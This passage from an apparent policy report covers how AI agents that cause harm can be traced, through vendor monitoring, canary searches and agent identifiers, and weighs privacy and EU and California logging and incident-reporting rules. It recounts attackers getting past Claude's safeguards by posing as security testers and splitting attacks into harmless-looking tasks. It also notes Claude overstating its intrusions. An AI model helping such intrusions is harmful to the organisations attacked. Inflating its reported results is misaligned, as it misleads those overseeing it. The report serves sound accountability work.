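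A standard request could still speed up a single case. Hugging Face and OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to connect their investigations, and they relied partly on luck.

### Tracing that begins with the vendor

A vendor can also start from its own logs and trace an attack to its victims. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected people using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

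The attackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They also divided the attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic says it eventually detected them because the activity was sustained. A victim would have seen only the part of the campaign aimed at its own systems, while Anthropic could connect attacks on many organisations.

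Anthropic's records also showed how much people had directed the agents, which no victim could have seen. These records are strong evidence about who set the task. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from scanning a system to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

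But vendor records can contain an agent's exaggerated claims. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets. If an agent reports a break-in in a transcript, that is a reason to contact the supposed victim, whose own logs can show whether it occurred.

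SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". An account and its transcripts are good evidence of what someone did with Claude but weaker evidence of which government employed that person, and Anthropic did not explain in its report how it made this link.

Anthropic could also see only the use of its own model. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone attacker who used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against several Mexican government bodies, so each company would have had only part of the record.

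A third approach is for agents to carry a standing identifier, as in the proposals for agent IDs.

| Method | What starts the search | What it can find | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary search | A victim notices the agent | The vendor's session and account | The victim notices nothing, or no vendor has a log |
| Vendor monitoring | The vendor notices suspicious use of its model | The account, the instructions and possible victims | The tasks look harmless, or the attacker uses another model |
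| Standing identifier | Anyone checks a request that carries the identifier | Whoever issued it, who can look up the operator | The agent shows no identifier, or a stolen one |

A standing identifier is the quickest method when it works, because the victim already has it when the harm occurs. It is least useful against operators who want to hide, since they can leave it out. Canary searches and vendor monitoring do not depend on the operator's honesty, so they are better suited to deliberate attacks.

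### Privacy

The case against permanent identification is that every user would give up some privacy so that investigators could trace the few agents that do harm. Suppose a woman has her agent compare fertility clinics and later look for an employment lawyer. If the agent shows the same identifier everywhere, the clinics and law firms could tell they had the same visitor. If a register links the identifier to her name, anyone who gets into the register could identify her. A new identifier for each run would make it harder for websites to link her visits, but the company that issued the identifiers could still link them.

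Chocron and colleagues list as an advantage of their protocol that ordinary operators do not have to register or reveal themselves. The vendor conducts the search and does not show the authority any unrelated sessions.

Tracing on request has its own privacy problems. It identifies anyone whose agent read a piece of text, whether or not they did anything wrong. A government could put a code on a banned newspaper's website and ask vendors whose agents had read it. A semantic search also runs a classifier over the private sessions of everyone active at the time, and most of its matches may be innocent.

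For these reasons, Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many they process and keep a record of each one. Before anyone acts on a match, someone at the vendor should review it or a legal process should take place. They also say that the more serious the consequences of a false match, the more carefully vendors and authorities should set the threshold.

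These limits seem necessary but incomplete. The vendor keeps each request secret from the operator, which makes sense during an investigation. But a customer who was wrongly identified could not object unless someone told them afterwards. Vendors in different countries may also disagree about which authorities are legitimate.

The protocol also depends on vendors storing what their customers' agents read. It therefore avoids the privacy risks of permanent identifiers partly by accepting the risks of keeping more private text for longer.

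### What the law requires companies to keep and report

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on logs, but most of them apply only to AI systems that the act classifies as high-risk based on their use or the products they belong to. The retailer's database agents would probably not qualify. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, also postponed several of the rules.

| Rule | Main requirement | Applies from |
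|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime | December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III; August 2, 2028, for products covered by Annex I |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers, the companies that supply such systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers, the organisations that use them, must do the same and report serious incidents | The same dates |
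| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to national authorities | August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state | January 1, 2026 |

Article 12 states the purpose of the logs but mostly does not specify their contents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help companies identify risks and substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use. The act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not expressly require a run identifier, a credential or the name of the user.

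datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* explains that providers and deployers each have to keep only the logs they control. This divides the evidence. If a company builds a recruitment agent on another company's model, that company is the provider of the high-risk system. The model's vendor may be neither the system's provider nor its deployer, so these articles may not require the vendor to keep the log that a canary search needs.

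The European Commission's *Article 26* shows that other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems, can also order the operators it supervises to preserve data, but only data that still exists when the order arrives.

The European Commission's *Article 73* normally gives a provider 15 days to report a serious incident after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. OpenAI took 29 days to validate its findings before it told Services Australia, and a rule allowing incomplete reports would have given it less reason to wait. Providers must also inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of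 the causes.

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement* lists the Article 73 reporting duty as in force since August 2, 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear how much the duty requires before then.

Where no law sets a minimum, vendors decide how long to keep customers' prompts. The period can depend on the product and the contract, and some vendors agree to store nothing for certain business customers. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check which of their agents' records would still exist after 90 days. The delays in the 2026 incidents show why the period matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had kept transcripts of their own runs, but if the only evidence had been in an ordinary customer log, a short retention period could have erased it:

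| Incident | Approximate delay | Would a 30-day log still cover it? | Would a six-month log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's GitHub incident | Up to 4 days until AISI's alert | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face | 11 days until OpenAI told it whose agents were involved | Yes | Yes |
| Services Australia | 83 days until OpenAI told the agency | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's April incident | 3 months until Anthropic found it | No | Yes |
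| Anthropic's January incident | 7 months until Anthropic found it | No | Probably not |

### Agents used only inside a laboratory

The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems were part of an internal test, not a product. Article 73 covers high-risk systems "placed on the Union market", meaning made available there, so it would not cover an agent that a developer used only in its own laboratory.

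The logging rules could apply to a few internal systems, because the act also covers companies that put a system into service for their own use in the EU. But the rules apply only to high-risk systems, and the act has exemptions for research and for development before release, so the rules probably wouldn't cover most laboratory tests.

The EU AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents, as the European Commission (2025) noted in its draft guidance on Article 73. This duty, in Article 55, has applied since August 2, 2025, and does not depend on a high-risk use. It fits a company like OpenAI better, but it is less clear how the duty applies to an incident caused by a research model that the company has not released.

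California's law covers more of what happens inside AI labs. MultiState (2025) says developers must report critical safety incidents that happen internally. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. If large developers assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, they must also send the state a summary. The usual interval is three months, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the Cal OES page for these reports.

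The incident has to be serious enough, though. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). But the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, and legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, with no reported deaths or losses on that scale, may not qualify.

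Even when a developer must report, the report may contain little that helps with attribution. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the required contents of an SB 53 report as the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The developer does not have to identify the run or the credentials the agent used. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and the state will begin publishing summaries in 2027. Neither SB 53 nor Article 73 requires the developer to send its report to the owner of the system the agent entered.
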